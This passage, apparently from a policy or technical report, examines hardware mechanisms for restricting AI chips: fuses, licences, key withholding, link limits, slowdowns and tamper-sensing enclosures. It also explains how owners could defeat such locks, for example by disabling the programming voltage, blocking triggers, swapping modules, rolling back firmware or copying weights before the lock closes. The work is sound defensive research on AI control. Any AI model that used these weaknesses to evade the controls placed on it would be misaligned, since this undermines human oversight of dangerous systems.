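| RMA (diagnosis of a returned chip) | L | L | L | K | K |

The other 15 words hold K in the first three states and L in RMA. A chip in PROD can move to RMA because every word moves forward, either to L or from B to K. A chip in PROD_END cannot, because words 12 and 16 would have to go back from L to K. A chip also cannot move between the two production states. Going from PROD to PROD_END would take word 0 back from B to A, and going from PROD_END to PROD would take words 12 and 16 back from L to B.

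So the cells enforce the ban on debugging a PROD_END chip, in addition to the logic that checks each request. Suppose an attacker disables that logic and orders the chip to write the RMA words over the PROD_END words. Words 12 and 16 already have all the ones of K and stay at L, and the rest advance to L. All 20 words are now L, which matches no state, so the chip stops working and the attacker gains no access to it. A comment in the design code, reproduced in OpenTitan's *Line Coverage for Module*, describes this outcome as a failed write that leaves the state corrupted.

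An earlier version of the OpenTitan document described a simpler scheme, with only the values A and B after the blank value. In that scheme, PROD_END and RMA differed in only one word. In the newer scheme, any two states differ in at least two words, so a fault in one word can no longer turn one state into another.

Reading the record needs as much care as writing it. When the chip powers up, the memory controller reads the record once and stores a copy in ordinary registers. It then checks the copy against the cells twice, first in ascending address order and then in descending order. The designers were guarding against attackers who force the memory to return all zeros or to read from the wrong address. All zeros represents the RAW state, in which a chip leaves the factory line before testing and almost nothing works. To leave RAW, someone has to supply a secret 128-bit value and restart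 the chip, so an attacker gains nothing by faking a blank record.

Some transitions require a secret value, and the controller limits how often anyone can guess it. A chip allows 24 transitions over its lifetime, including failed attempts, and counts them in 24 further words of one-time-programmable memory. It records each attempt before checking the value, so cutting the power after a wrong guess doesn't undo the count. After 24, the controller rejects further requests and the chip stays in its current state. On an AI chip, the limit should apply only to requests that loosen restrictions. If failed attempts to restrict the chip also counted, an owner could send 24 forged triggers and leave it permanently open.

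OpenTitan also separates permanent shutdown from its emergency response to attacks. Anyone who sends the right command can permanently disable a chip by moving it to the SCRAP state, even without the owner's consent. When the chip detects an attack, it enters a temporary state with the same effect instead of moving itself to SCRAP. Switching the power off and on ends this state, which limits the damage from a false alarm.

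CHIPS Alliance's *ss hardware spec*, for the open-source root of trust Caliptra, describes a similar design that includes a fuse controller and a life-cycle controller, with a token for leaving the RAW state.

### Rollback counters

A restriction may depend partly on firmware, such as code that reads the fuse and sets the chip's speed. An owner could then try to install an older version from before the manufacturer added that code. The old version would still pass a signature check, because the manufacturer did sign it. A rollback counter helps by recording the oldest version that the chip may still run.

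Let n be the number of fuses burned so far and v the security version in a piece of firmware. The chip runs the firmware only if

v ≥ n,

and once the new version has started properly, the chip burns fuses until n = v. If n is 3 and the maker releases version 4 to close a hole, the chip starts it and burns one more fuse. Version 3 will then no longer run, even with a valid signature. The order matters. If the chip burned the fuse first and the update then turned out to be faulty, the owner would have a device that rejected the old firmware and could not run the new one.

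An ordinary binary counter breaks the bit-order rule as soon as it goes from 01 to 10, so the counter has to keep a tally that uses up one cell per count. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider burned fuses practical only for events that happen rarely and don't reach high numbers. For a count that rises constantly, such as the number of arithmetic operations a chip has performed, they suggest flash memory, with a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails. Still, the count need not be tiny. Petrie calculates that a chip that used one licence a day for five years would need about 2,000 antifuse bits to count them.

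Because of the counter, an owner cannot undo a security update, even if the new firmware runs slower or drops a feature she relied on. If a repair shop installs an old copy of the firmware, the device will not start.

Precursor, a handheld computer for secure applications, has a fuse with a similar effect, although it restricts where the device's software comes from rather than how old it is. The owner can configure the circuits of Precursor's main chip. In bunnie studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, the makers recommend that owners have the device generate an encryption key, burn the key into the chip, encrypt the configuration with it, and then burn a fuse that prevents the device from starting from any other source. Owners then glue a metal lid over the circuit board with epoxy. The makers cannot repair or replace a unit after an owner has tried to seal it, so the owner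 bears that risk. A Precursor owner chooses the lock and benefits from it, whereas the operator of a locked AI server would bear similar losses for other people's safety and so would have a reason to look for weak points.

### How to keep the record from changing

The easiest way to attack a one-way transition is to prevent it, because a fuse or antifuse that receives no programming voltage stays at 0. Petrie notes that writing to antifuses depends on a high-voltage source outside the security circuit, which an attacker may be able to disable. In Petrie's design, this source would probably be a charge pump, a circuit that raises the supply voltage, shared between several security blocks. An owner who found it could disable writing in many blocks at once.

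OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists an alert that the controller raises when a write fails. After every requested transition, successful or not, the controller switches off its outputs until the chip restarts. But if the write never reached the cells, the restarted chip reads its old state. That is tolerable for a security chip whose maker wants the state to advance. The owner of an AI chip, however, could cut the programming voltage, let the trigger arrive, then restart the machine and keep using it. To make this harder, the chip could burn a spare cell at every start to test whether it can still write, and not run if the test fails. The owner would then have to restore the voltage for each start and keep the trigger from arriving again.

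Keeping the trigger from reaching the chip is even easier, because it may only require unplugging a network cable. Expiring licences, described earlier, are the usual remedy.

An attacker can also look for a clean record. In the eight-cell example, a new chip contains 00000000 and is therefore open. If the record is in a small security chip beside the AI chip, swapping in an unused one resets the lock. The same encoding helps anyone who can make the cells read as zeros. OpenTitan's treatment of RAW suggests a better assignment:

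- 00000000: blank, does not run
- 00001111: open
- 11111111: restricted

The manufacturer programs the first four cells when it commissions the chip. A chip with all zeros then no longer counts as open, so a blank replacement is useless without the manufacturer's key. The change needs no extra cells, but it removes the sealed state. It also doesn't protect against a blocked write, because a chip that never leaves 00001111 stays open.

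A record has no effect unless some circuit or code reads it and enforces the restriction. If firmware does this, anyone who can replace the firmware can remove the restriction, so the lock depends on the rollback counter and the signature check. The OpenTitan project considered managing the life cycle in software but decided against it, partly to keep critical security functions in logic gates or read-only code. Its life cycle controller sends the decoded state to the rest of the chip over dedicated signals. Each signal has four wires, with 0101 for on and 1010 for off, and every other pattern is invalid. Switching between these two patterns flips every bit, which is possible because a wire, unlike a fuse, can change back.

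A chip may not respond to a newly written fuse immediately, because chips often read their fuses only at power-up. Documentation in the Open Secura repository describes newly written values in such memory as "staged" until the next power cycle. A server partway through a three-month training run might not restart for weeks. The one-way transition should therefore end with a forced stop, as it does in OpenTitan, so that the chip cannot continue in its old state.

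### Locked unless permitted

Most of these attacks take something away: a voltage, a message, a reading. They work because the lock described so far treats absence as freedom. Let R be true if the chip reads a recorded restriction. In an "open until told" design,

full speed = not R,

and anything that keeps R false leaves the machine open, including honest faults such as a dead cell or a broken cable. A "locked unless permitted" design adds a condition P, which is true only while the chip holds a valid permission:

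full speed = P and not R.

An attacker can still keep R false by cutting a cable, but making P true requires forging a signature, stealing a key or altering the circuit that checks P, all of which are harder. OpenTitan applies the same principle just after power-up. Its controller starts in RAW, and the processor cannot run code until the controller has read a valid state and checks on the start-up code have finished.

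P cannot be a fuse on its own, because a permission burned into a fuse would never expire, and P has to expire unless someone renews it. In Petrie's design, each security block has an allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with every authorised operation. Restarting the chip therefore leaves its owner with no allowance until she obtains a new licence, whereas it might help an owner who had blocked a write. Battery-backed memory also loses its contents if someone cuts the power, and Precursor's makers plan a circuit that would erase keys in such memory within a fraction of a second. They warn that a false alarm could erase a valuable key just as fast.

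The safer default makes honest users depend on whoever grants the permission. A network failure can stop a hospital's server as well as a smuggler's, and Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would stop permanently. Longer licences and spare copies of the keys reduce these risks, but a missing permission, like a missing verdict, should still suspend the chip's work without ever burning a fuse.

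## How the locked state limits what the machine can do

Designers can tie the recorded restriction to many different functions, from the start-up sequence to the speed of a single cache. Which functions they choose determines how much an honest owner loses and how much work an attacker faces.

| Restriction | What it cuts off | What still works | What an attacker has to replace or obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
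| Refusing to start | All computation | Only the circuit that checks for permission | The checking circuit, or most of its copies |
| Withholding the key to the weights | Models encrypted for that chip | All other software, including unencrypted models | The key, or a decrypted copy of the weights |
| Limiting links | Large training runs and bulk copying | Jobs that fit inside one chip or server | The part that applies the limit |
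| Slowing the chip | Speed | Everything, but later | The circuit that sets the speed, or simply more chips |

### Refusing to start

CNAS proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and it held a current licence, where the rules required one. Because a blocked chip can't run anything, the designer doesn't have to distinguish dangerous work from harmless work, but the owner also loses harmless uses such as weather forecasting.

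Because a single module makes the decision, an attacker who gets past that circuit regains full use of the chip. The kill switch in Forzani's thesis also has one checking module. It adds less than a millionth to the area of a GPU and checks its 64-byte signal in about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at 1.4 gigahertz.

Petrie's design uses more silicon to remove the single point of failure. Its off-switch consists of thousands of small security blocks scattered among the chip's ordinary circuits, and each block independently controls whether a circuit can run. Each block holds the use allowance described earlier, which starts at zero, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance runs out, the block halts its circuit. The design relies on expiry because no "off" signal can reliably reach a hidden chip.

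To obtain a licence, a block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip's owner passes the number to the authoriser, who signs it and sends the signature back. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit and then raises its allowance. If a block performs a billion operations a second, a one-day licence has to add 8.64 × 10¹³ operations.

The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence, because each licence is valid only for the number the authoriser signed. Suppose a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, use two licences per block per day for five years. The authoriser will then have signed about 3.7 × 10¹³ of the 2¹²⁸ possible numbers, so the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁵.

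Each block also performs a small job that is essential to the chip. It might do additions, or route data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If a block without an allowance stops routing, the calculation comes out wrong. Removing the block doesn't help the attacker, because that removes the routing too. Petrie would place the transistors that check licences right beside those that do the essential job, so that any attempt to alter one risks damaging the other.

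The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of the space in each block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings the whole block to roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks need 4 × 10⁸ transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Having so many blocks also reverses the usual position in computer security, where an attacker needs to find only one hole. Suppose someone can disable a block without harming its essential circuit 99.9% of the time. If the attempts are independent, all 10,000 succeed with probability

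0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about once in 22,000 chips. A flaw common to every block would ruin this calculation, since one trick would then open them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on the same chip. Some blocks would use a different signature method, some would share a secret key with the authoriser, and some would use no cryptography at all, only a long list of secret bits from which each licence has to reveal a random selection.

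The design has practical drawbacks besides the silicon it needs. Petrie estimates that a chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each round of licences, which may worry the operator of a data centre that allows no outside connection. At 16 bytes per block, that estimate fits roughly a thousand blocks, while 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. A faulty block could also stop an honest customer's work. Petrie presents the off-switch as a design that has not been built into a chip.

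### Turning the off-switch into a lock

Petrie's off-switch is reversible. A chip that has been idle for a year restarts as soon as valid licences arrive, without anyone touching it. A lock that software cannot reopen needs an additional mechanism. The one described next is inferred from the components of Petrie's design, but Petrie does not propose it and no one has tested it.

The simplest addition is a fuse that stops a block from accepting licences. If F is true once the fuse has burned, the rule for raising the allowance becomes

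accept = valid signature and matching number and not F.

After F burns, the block uses up its remaining allowance and then halts permanently. If licences last several days, the chip could keep working for that long, so the transition should end with a forced restart, which sets every allowance to zero.

A single fuse for the whole chip would bring back the single point of failure, because an attacker could cut the one wire that carries its state. Each block therefore needs its own cell. If a few of the 10,000 cells fail to burn, the other blocks still halt and the chip is still useless. An attacker can prevent all the cells from burning by disabling the shared supply of programming voltage, but the authoriser can then stop issuing licences, which also stops the chip.

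Licence expiry alone restricts the chip only while the authoriser refuses to sign a new licence. A thief with the signing key could restart the chip, and so could an authoriser under pressure from a government or a large customer. Once the fuse is burned, even a genuine licence has no effect. This protects the restriction from the people who administer it, but it also prevents them from correcting a mistake by sending a message.

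An authoriser could also make the transition one-way by deliberately destroying the signing key, which Petrie lists among the attacks to guard against. This needs no change to the chip, but it would stop every chip that relies on the same key, and outsiders could never be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

Because the burned cells would be spread across the processor, the owner could probably restore the machine only by replacing the whole chip. A designer who wanted a cheaper repair would have to put the cells in a separate part, which an attacker could also swap more easily.

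### Withholding the key to the weights

A less drastic lock stops one model and leaves the chip free for other work. The developer distributes the model's weights only in encrypted form, and the chip gets the key only if it passes certain checks.

*Amulet* (2025), a design for protecting models on users' own devices, follows a common sequence. The device's trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that even the operating system cannot read, first proves to the developer's server that it is genuine (remote attestation). The user downloads the encrypted weights, and the protected area decrypts them with a key derived from the attestation. *Amulet* then scrambles the weights mathematically so that an ordinary, untrusted GPU can do most of the calculation without revealing them.

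Naskar (2026), in *Tessera*, ties the key to one particular chip. At manufacture, the chip receives a pair of keys, with the private one stored in fuses that only a secure part of the chip can read. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key k and sends the chip a small package,

B = Encrypt(pk, k ∥ h),

where pk is the chip's public key, h identifies the application that may use the model, and ∥ joins the two. Only the private key in that chip can open B. If the application matches h, the secure part passes k to a decryption circuit between the main memory and the AI processor. Otherwise, loading stops. A copy of the encrypted weights is useless on another chip.

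To turn this into a lock, the secure part would also check the recorded state:

release k = right application and not R,

with R true if the chip reads a recorded restriction. This condition is another inference, as Naskar's aim is to enforce commercial licences. The chip would also have to erase any weights it had already decrypted. *Tessera* includes a circuit that does this whenever the processor switches to another program, and Naskar calculates that it takes 5 to 10 microseconds. The loss of the key can be permanent, too, because the controller could destroy the private key by programming every 0 in its fuses to 1.

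Naskar reports evidence that models need this protection. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices, an attacker with administrator rights recovered every byte of three small neural networks from memory without exploiting any flaw. The evidence that the protection would work is weaker. Naskar timed encryption and memory access on existing machines and found that encryption was faster, so a chip could do both at once. Based on these timings, he projects that *Tessera* would retain 98.4% of the maximum memory speed. No one had yet manufactured the chip, and the design assumes that attackers do not open it or disturb it with voltage or laser pulses.

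### Limiting links between chips

A lock can also leave each chip at full speed and restrict what passes between it and other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links would end the training run. A model that fits inside one server would answer questions as before.

The time to move S bytes over a link with a limit of B bytes per second is

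T = S / B.

Transferring one terabyte (10¹² bytes) of weights takes about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, the limit in the proposal mentioned earlier for confining chips to approved groups. At 10 kilobytes a second, it takes more than three years.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to guard against theft. The draft standard describes how an AI company might withstand the most capable state attackers. It covers models that have passed capability thresholds set by the company, so it also ties a hardware restriction to a finding about what a model can do. Machines that handle such a model's weights sit in an isolated network within one building, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap holds even if nobody notices the attack. Someone has to carry larger transfers out of the building on encrypted storage devices.

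Training a model across several sites might then become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange their updates once a day on physical media, but they treat the problem as an open question. They also point out that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need from the model.

That gap in size makes the cap useless against some dangers. A 2,000-word explanation of how to make a virus takes up about 12 kilobytes, so it passes through the 10-kilobyte-per-second limit in little more than a second. Limiting links suits a threshold that concerns theft of the model, self-copying, or further training. It does little about the danger in this report's opening example, where a short text can cause the harm.

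Where the limit is applied also matters. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that network cards are well placed to observe work that involves many AI chips, because they sit on the main data path between servers. Amazon already uses such cards as a security boundary between its cloud customers. But an owner can replace a network card. For a lock, the AI chip's own link circuits should therefore apply the limit, or the chip should exchange data only with a card that can prove its identity.

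### Slowing the chip

The mildest restriction lets everything run, but more slowly. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani, with two Princeton colleagues, published the most detailed study of such slowdowns. They set up a simulator that models a GPU clock cycle by clock cycle to resemble Nvidia's A100. They reduced one resource at a time, to as little as an eighth of its normal amount, and measured the speed of the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's work.

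A language model works in two phases. It first reads the whole prompt, handling many tokens at once, and then generates its answer one token at a time. The four mechanisms that the researchers selected affect these phases very differently:

| Resource, at the deepest cut | Speed lost when reading the prompt | Speed lost when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size, cut to 1/8 | 80% | 3% |
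| L2 cache delay, raised eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache response rate, cut to 1/8 | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory ports, cut to 1/8 | 63% | 17% |

The L2 cache is fast memory that all the chip's cores share, while "shared memory", despite its name, is a small store inside each core. When the model reads a prompt, the cores use the same data repeatedly, so a smaller cache forces them to fetch it again from slower memory. A longer memory delay hardly matters in this phase, because the cores have other calculations to do while they wait. When the model generates text, the cores have little to calculate for each piece of data they fetch, so they stand idle during the delay.

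The choice of mechanism can therefore change the result a great deal. Suppose a request takes 1 second to read and 9 seconds to answer. An 80% loss of speed makes a phase five times as long, so the cut in cache size gives

1/0.20 + 9/0.97 ≈ 14 seconds,

whereas the longer delay gives

1/0.97 + 9/0.20 ≈ 46 seconds.

An operator could weaken the delay by processing many requests together, which makes generation behave more like reading. In the simulations, the most effective mechanism changed when the chip processed between 512 and 1,024 tokens at once. A lock should therefore apply both kinds of cuts.

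The researchers also ran six programs unrelated to language models, in areas such as scientific computing and graphics. The cuts slowed these far less, although restricting shared memory hurt one physics simulation. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program. Each mechanism needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells. The effects of the three mechanisms that act on reading settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond at the A100's normal speed.

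All these speed losses come from a simulation, and no one has made a chip with these controls. The researchers estimated the effect on three complete models by adding up simulated times for each model's main calculations. They also assumed that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access. The controls are adjustable, so a one-way version would need fuses to set a minimum slowdown that no command could lower.

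Ma and Forzani argue that slowing a dangerous system gives people time to investigate, or forces the system to switch to a weaker model. This is plausible for an AI agent that is breaking into computers faster than defenders can respond. Slowing helps much less against a person who wants one dangerous answer and can wait 46 seconds for it. An owner who only needs to serve many users can recover the lost output by using about five times as many chips.

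### The lock is in the chip, but the ability is in the weights

Each of these restrictions applies to a machine, but the evaluation that triggered it tested a model. If an administrator copied the file containing the model's weights to another server the day before the lock closed, the company loses some hardware, but the dangerous model still runs on the other server. This is the binding problem: the lock works only if the model cannot run anywhere else.

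*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to tie weights to hardware. The weights can be encrypted so that only authorised chips can use them. They can be made to depend on a chip's "fingerprint", the tiny manufacturing differences unique to it, so that only that chip computes correctly with them. Or a manufacturer can build the weights into the silicon.

Encryption is the closest to practical use. Besides *Tessera*, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using the security hardware in personal devices to stop licensed weights from being moved between them. The paper describes the idea as novel to its authors' knowledge, but Naskar had published a similar scheme four months earlier.

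Current data-centre chips do not fully protect a model's weights. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access can still read decrypted weights from a chip's main memory, even if the chip supports confidential computing, the commercial name for this kind of protection. Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to arrive encrypted, become readable only inside the AI chip, and leave encrypted again. They find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the server's central processor for part of their isolation, and that manufacturers' security promises exclude physical attacks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also notes that most confidential computing still depends on central processors. It calls for guarantees against cloning, because without them someone could copy a protected environment before the lock closed and keep using the copy.

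Even flawless encryption would restrict only copies made after the weights are encrypted. The developer normally has the original weights and can encrypt them for new chips at any time. Encryption can therefore stop a customer or a thief from escaping the lock, but it can stop the developer only if the weights have never existed in readable form outside guarded chips and someone else must approve each new chip that receives them. A model whose weights the developer has already published can't meet either condition.

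Petrie suggests an extension in which licences permit a chip to compute only with specified weights. Even a thief who could read every weight in a stolen copy could then run it only on a chip without these blocks, because the authoriser would not license that model. Changing one weight wouldn't help, since the altered model would have no licence either.

### Building the weights into the silicon

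The binding problem is different if the model is part of the chip. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has made such a chip, the HC1, which contains Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the weights are in mask ROM, so nobody can change them after manufacture. Heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the chip can run no other model.

The motive is speed. Taalas claims that HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as many as its competitors, but AI Central found no published independent tests. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic concedes that storing each weight in only 3 or 6 bits makes the model somewhat worse. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval.

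A lock on such a chip restrains both the model and the machine. No model file on the server needs guarding, and if the chip does not start, that copy of the model cannot run. Unlike an ordinary chip, this one would be made after the model is trained, so an evaluator could test the finished model first, and the strictest safeguard would be not to make the chip.

A lock could still be useful after HC1 is manufactured, because customers can adjust the chip's behaviour with adapters, which are small sets of additional weights stored in rewritable memory. An adapter might remove the model's safety training or make the model better at a dangerous task. A hardware lock on this kind of chip could disable the adapter memory and leave the original model running, a narrower restriction than any of the four above.

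Someone might also try to read the weights out of the silicon. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for chips of this type, estimates that extracting them would cost 25 times as much as it would from a system that stores weights as software. That could deter a hobbyist, but probably not a state or a company that would otherwise spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

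The hardware also limits the size of the model. Taalas' next chip, HC2, targets models of about 20 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). At that density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 50 chips. Each new model also needs new silicon, though Taalas says only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change and the process takes about two months. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes a similar saving by encoding the weights in the metal wiring, and claims that this cuts the cost of the manufacturing masks by a factor of 112.

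HC1 also shows why building a model into a chip does not by itself solve the binding problem. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, so locking every HC1 would not make the model harder to obtain. A compressed version runs very slowly on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card.

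## Physical unlocking, and telling it apart from tampering

A restricted server stays restricted until someone physically changes part of it. Sometimes this is the right thing to do, for example if the tests that triggered the lock shared a flaw, or if the company has deleted the dangerous model and wants to use the machine for weather forecasts. The lock therefore has to let an authorized technician make the change while stopping an unauthorized one with the same tools.

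### Four ways to change the hardware

The smallest change is to move a jumper, a metal bridge between two pins on a circuit board, or to remove a screw that does the same job. A technician can also replace a plug-in security module that holds the lock's record. A larger repair is to replace the whole board that carries the AI chip. A technician can instead unsolder the chip and fit a new one, which keeps the original board but risks ruining it. The ranking below is rough and inferred from how servers are put together.

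| Change | Cost of parts | Time per machine | Skill | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper or screw | Almost nothing | Minutes | Anyone with a screwdriver | None, unless a seal covers it |
| Security module | Low | Minutes, plus delivery | Server technician | A new module identity, and the old module |
| Board with its AI chip | High | About an hour, plus delivery | Server technician | A new chip identity and purchase records |
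| AI chip alone | High | Days, in a workshop | Soldering specialist | A new chip identity and marks of soldering |

The module looks like the best compromise, and server makers already have a standard for something similar. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the Datacenter Secure Control Module, a card that manages a server and handles some of its security. Operators can replace the card without replacing the motherboard. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, mostly follows the standard.

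Installing an unused module would reset the lock, so the AI chip has to reject any module it does not recognize. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions the necessary technique, which is to pair the chip cryptographically with one particular security processor so that the chip cannot run without that processor.

All four changes need a person at the machine, and that raises the cost of an attack in a way a password cannot. If D is the cost of working out an attack and c the cost of carrying it out on one machine, then N machines cost

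D + cN.

For a software attack, c is close to zero. Petrie's off-switch is meant to deny a secret project 10,000 chips, which fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. At two hours a server, physically unlocking them would take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks for ten technicians, any of whom could reveal the project. An honest operator whose servers had all locked by mistake would need the same six weeks.

### The screw in the Chromebook

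Older Chromebooks, the laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, have a physical lock on the first program they run. That program sits in a flash memory chip and checks the next program before starting it. *Write protection*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind ChromeOS, explains that a wire makes the chip block any change to the part of its memory that holds the first program. A screw on the circuit board keeps the wire in its protecting state, so even malware with every permission in the operating system cannot rewrite the program.

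To unlock the laptop, its owner shuts it down, opens the case, removes the screw and restarts. She then runs a command to clear a second lock, a software setting that nobody can clear while the screw is in. Google wanted this to require extended physical access and a fair amount of effort. Nothing in the laptop checks who removed the screw, so opening the case serves as authorization. The Chromium project defends this by arguing that buyers fully own their devices and should be free to run other software on them. Google's engineers also need a way to repair the firmware of new models during development.

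The screw shows that a very cheap part can stop software from changing one setting in a mass-produced computer. But the screw protects the owner from malware, so it provides little evidence about whether such a part would resist an owner. The operator of a locked AI server may want to remove the screw.

Unlocking firmware by removing a screw also leaves no evidence. According to Chromium's *Firmware / EC write protection*, the user can put the screw back after clearing the settings, and the firmware stays writable. An inspector who found the screw in place could not tell whether the firmware had been unlocked. On an AI server, each unlocking should therefore leave a permanent mark, such as a burned fuse.

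Google later gave control of the wire to a security chip, which can restrict unlocking to the device's owner. Unlocking also became easier, because the owner can use a special debugging cable instead of opening the laptop, according to Chromium. Newer models also verify the protected firmware, but Chromium's account is that a key combination suspends that check for 15 minutes. Someone still has to be at the machine, but Google writes and controls the security chip's firmware, so the decision to unlock again depends partly on software.

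### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Department of Defense safety manual, says the weapon's prearming circuits will not work without the code. The lock's stated purpose is to "delay" unauthorised people, not necessarily to stop them. The chapter also lists active protection systems, which may detect tampering and disable critical components, and a command that disables those components deliberately. For some weapons, crews keep a critical component in separate secure storage until an authenticated order arrives.

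People could wire around the earliest links fairly easily, so designers buried later ones deep inside the weapon. According to public accounts of these later models, too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass will disable the weapon until it is reassembled at the factory, so a thief who attacks the lock should be left with a weapon that doesn't work.

The permissive action link is a precedent for tamper response more than for physical unlocking, because the authorised user enters a code and replaces nothing, and rebuilding follows an attack. It does show that a nuclear state has relied for decades on a lock meant to defeat someone who holds the entire device. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the lock would do this, because the details are secret and there is no public record of serious attacks. The lock also works under easier conditions than it would in a data centre. Soldiers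 guard the weapons and their custodians want the lock to hold, whereas the owner of an AI chip can buy a second one and practise breaking its lock.

Nuclear engineers also worry that a lock could block authorised use. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires a weapon to always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) accordingly requires protection against both unauthorised use and "denial of authorized use". A false tamper alarm on an AI server would also deny authorised use. This would usually mean lost money and work, so an AI lock can probably accept a higher risk of false alarms than a weapon can in order to prevent unauthorised use.

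### The same movements, with and without permission

A lid sensor can detect that the lid has moved, but not whether the person opening it has permission, so a device that accepts authorised changes needs another way to tell them from tampering.

It seems safer to design the machine so that an authorised change never requires opening the protected enclosure. The AI chip, its memory and its security processor would be sealed inside, with the replaceable module outside. Any opening of the enclosure would then count as an attack, even if the manufacturer's own technician did it. The alternative is to let a signed message switch off the sensors before the technician arrives, but anyone who stole the signing keys could do the same and open the enclosure without triggering them. The sealed arrangement is an inference from parts that other people have proposed, and nobody has tested it as a lock.

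The module should also hold a secret key that never leaves it and use the key to sign a fresh random number from the chip, as the authoriser does for Petrie's licences. If the module only carried a signed permission into the machine, an attacker with a copy of that permission could send it by software without installing the module. The exchange has to run over wires that the server's main processor cannot reach, because otherwise software could pass the number to a module in another building and relay the signature back.

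### When evidence of tampering is enough

Tamper evidence lets someone discover an intrusion afterwards. Tamper resistance makes the intrusion harder, and tamper response tries to make it useless by acting while it happens. The simplest tamper evidence is a warranty sticker over a screw, but bunnie studios points out that an attacker can replace the sticker with a copy, even if it is holographic. Random patterns, such as the fibres in a paper seal or the glitter in nail polish painted across a seam, are harder to copy. Precursor's makers suggest that owners draw something on tissue paper and set it in the epoxy over the circuit board, since people readily recognise their own drawings. Seals don't reveal attacks that leave the case closed, such as reading secrets from the device's power consumption.

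According to *Technical Options*, evidence can suffice where inspectors have access to the chips and nobody needs to stop the misuse immediately. Inspectors do not have to examine everything. If an owner has opened a fraction f of the servers and an inspector examines s of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − f)ˢ.

Suppose the owner has opened 125 of the 1,250 servers and the inspector examines 30. The chance of finding at least one broken seal is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the inspector recognises only half of the broken seals, it is still about 79%. This is why the report's confidence in seals and cameras, which it bases on nuclear monitoring, is still reasonable even though it concedes that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable. But if the owner has opened only five servers, the chance falls to about 11%, even if the inspector recognises every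 broken seal.

So inspections work well when harm requires thousands of chips, as in a large training run. They work poorly in the virus example because one unlocked server could produce the dangerous instructions in an afternoon, and an inspector who found the broken seal a month later would be too late to prevent it.

Between visits, each chip can send a regular "all OK" signal, and inspectors can investigate any chip that misses one. A missing signal, like a missing licence, should not lead to anything permanent.

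### Enclosures that detect a breach

Evidence of tampering comes too late to guarantee what a chip will do in future, so *Technical Options* calls for an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can reach the controls. One design embeds a long, winding conductor in the walls. A circuit inside continuously measures the conductor's capacitance (its ability to hold charge) or the resistance of a similar mesh. A drill that cuts or displaces the conductor changes the reading. Another design fills the enclosure with radio waves and monitors their pattern for changes, but its developers had tested the prototype only with metal probes.

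Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes. Each should be able to trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker cannot disable them all by disabling one circuit.

Such enclosures exist for smaller devices. Makers have used them for more than 20 years around cryptographic coprocessors, the cards that banks and others use to guard keys. IBM and Private Machines sell models with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard. No one has publicly broken the current models, although someone broke an older IBM one. *Technical Options*, by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, still says that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, at an unknown cost per device.

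In a different type of enclosure, the walls generate the key. This uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a secret number from tiny manufacturing differences. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a conductive mesh with random variations into the wall.
2. Each time the device starts, a circuit measures the mesh and turns the result into a key.
3. The key decrypts something that the chip needs, such as its firmware.
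4. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurements differ, the key comes out wrong and the firmware stays unreadable.

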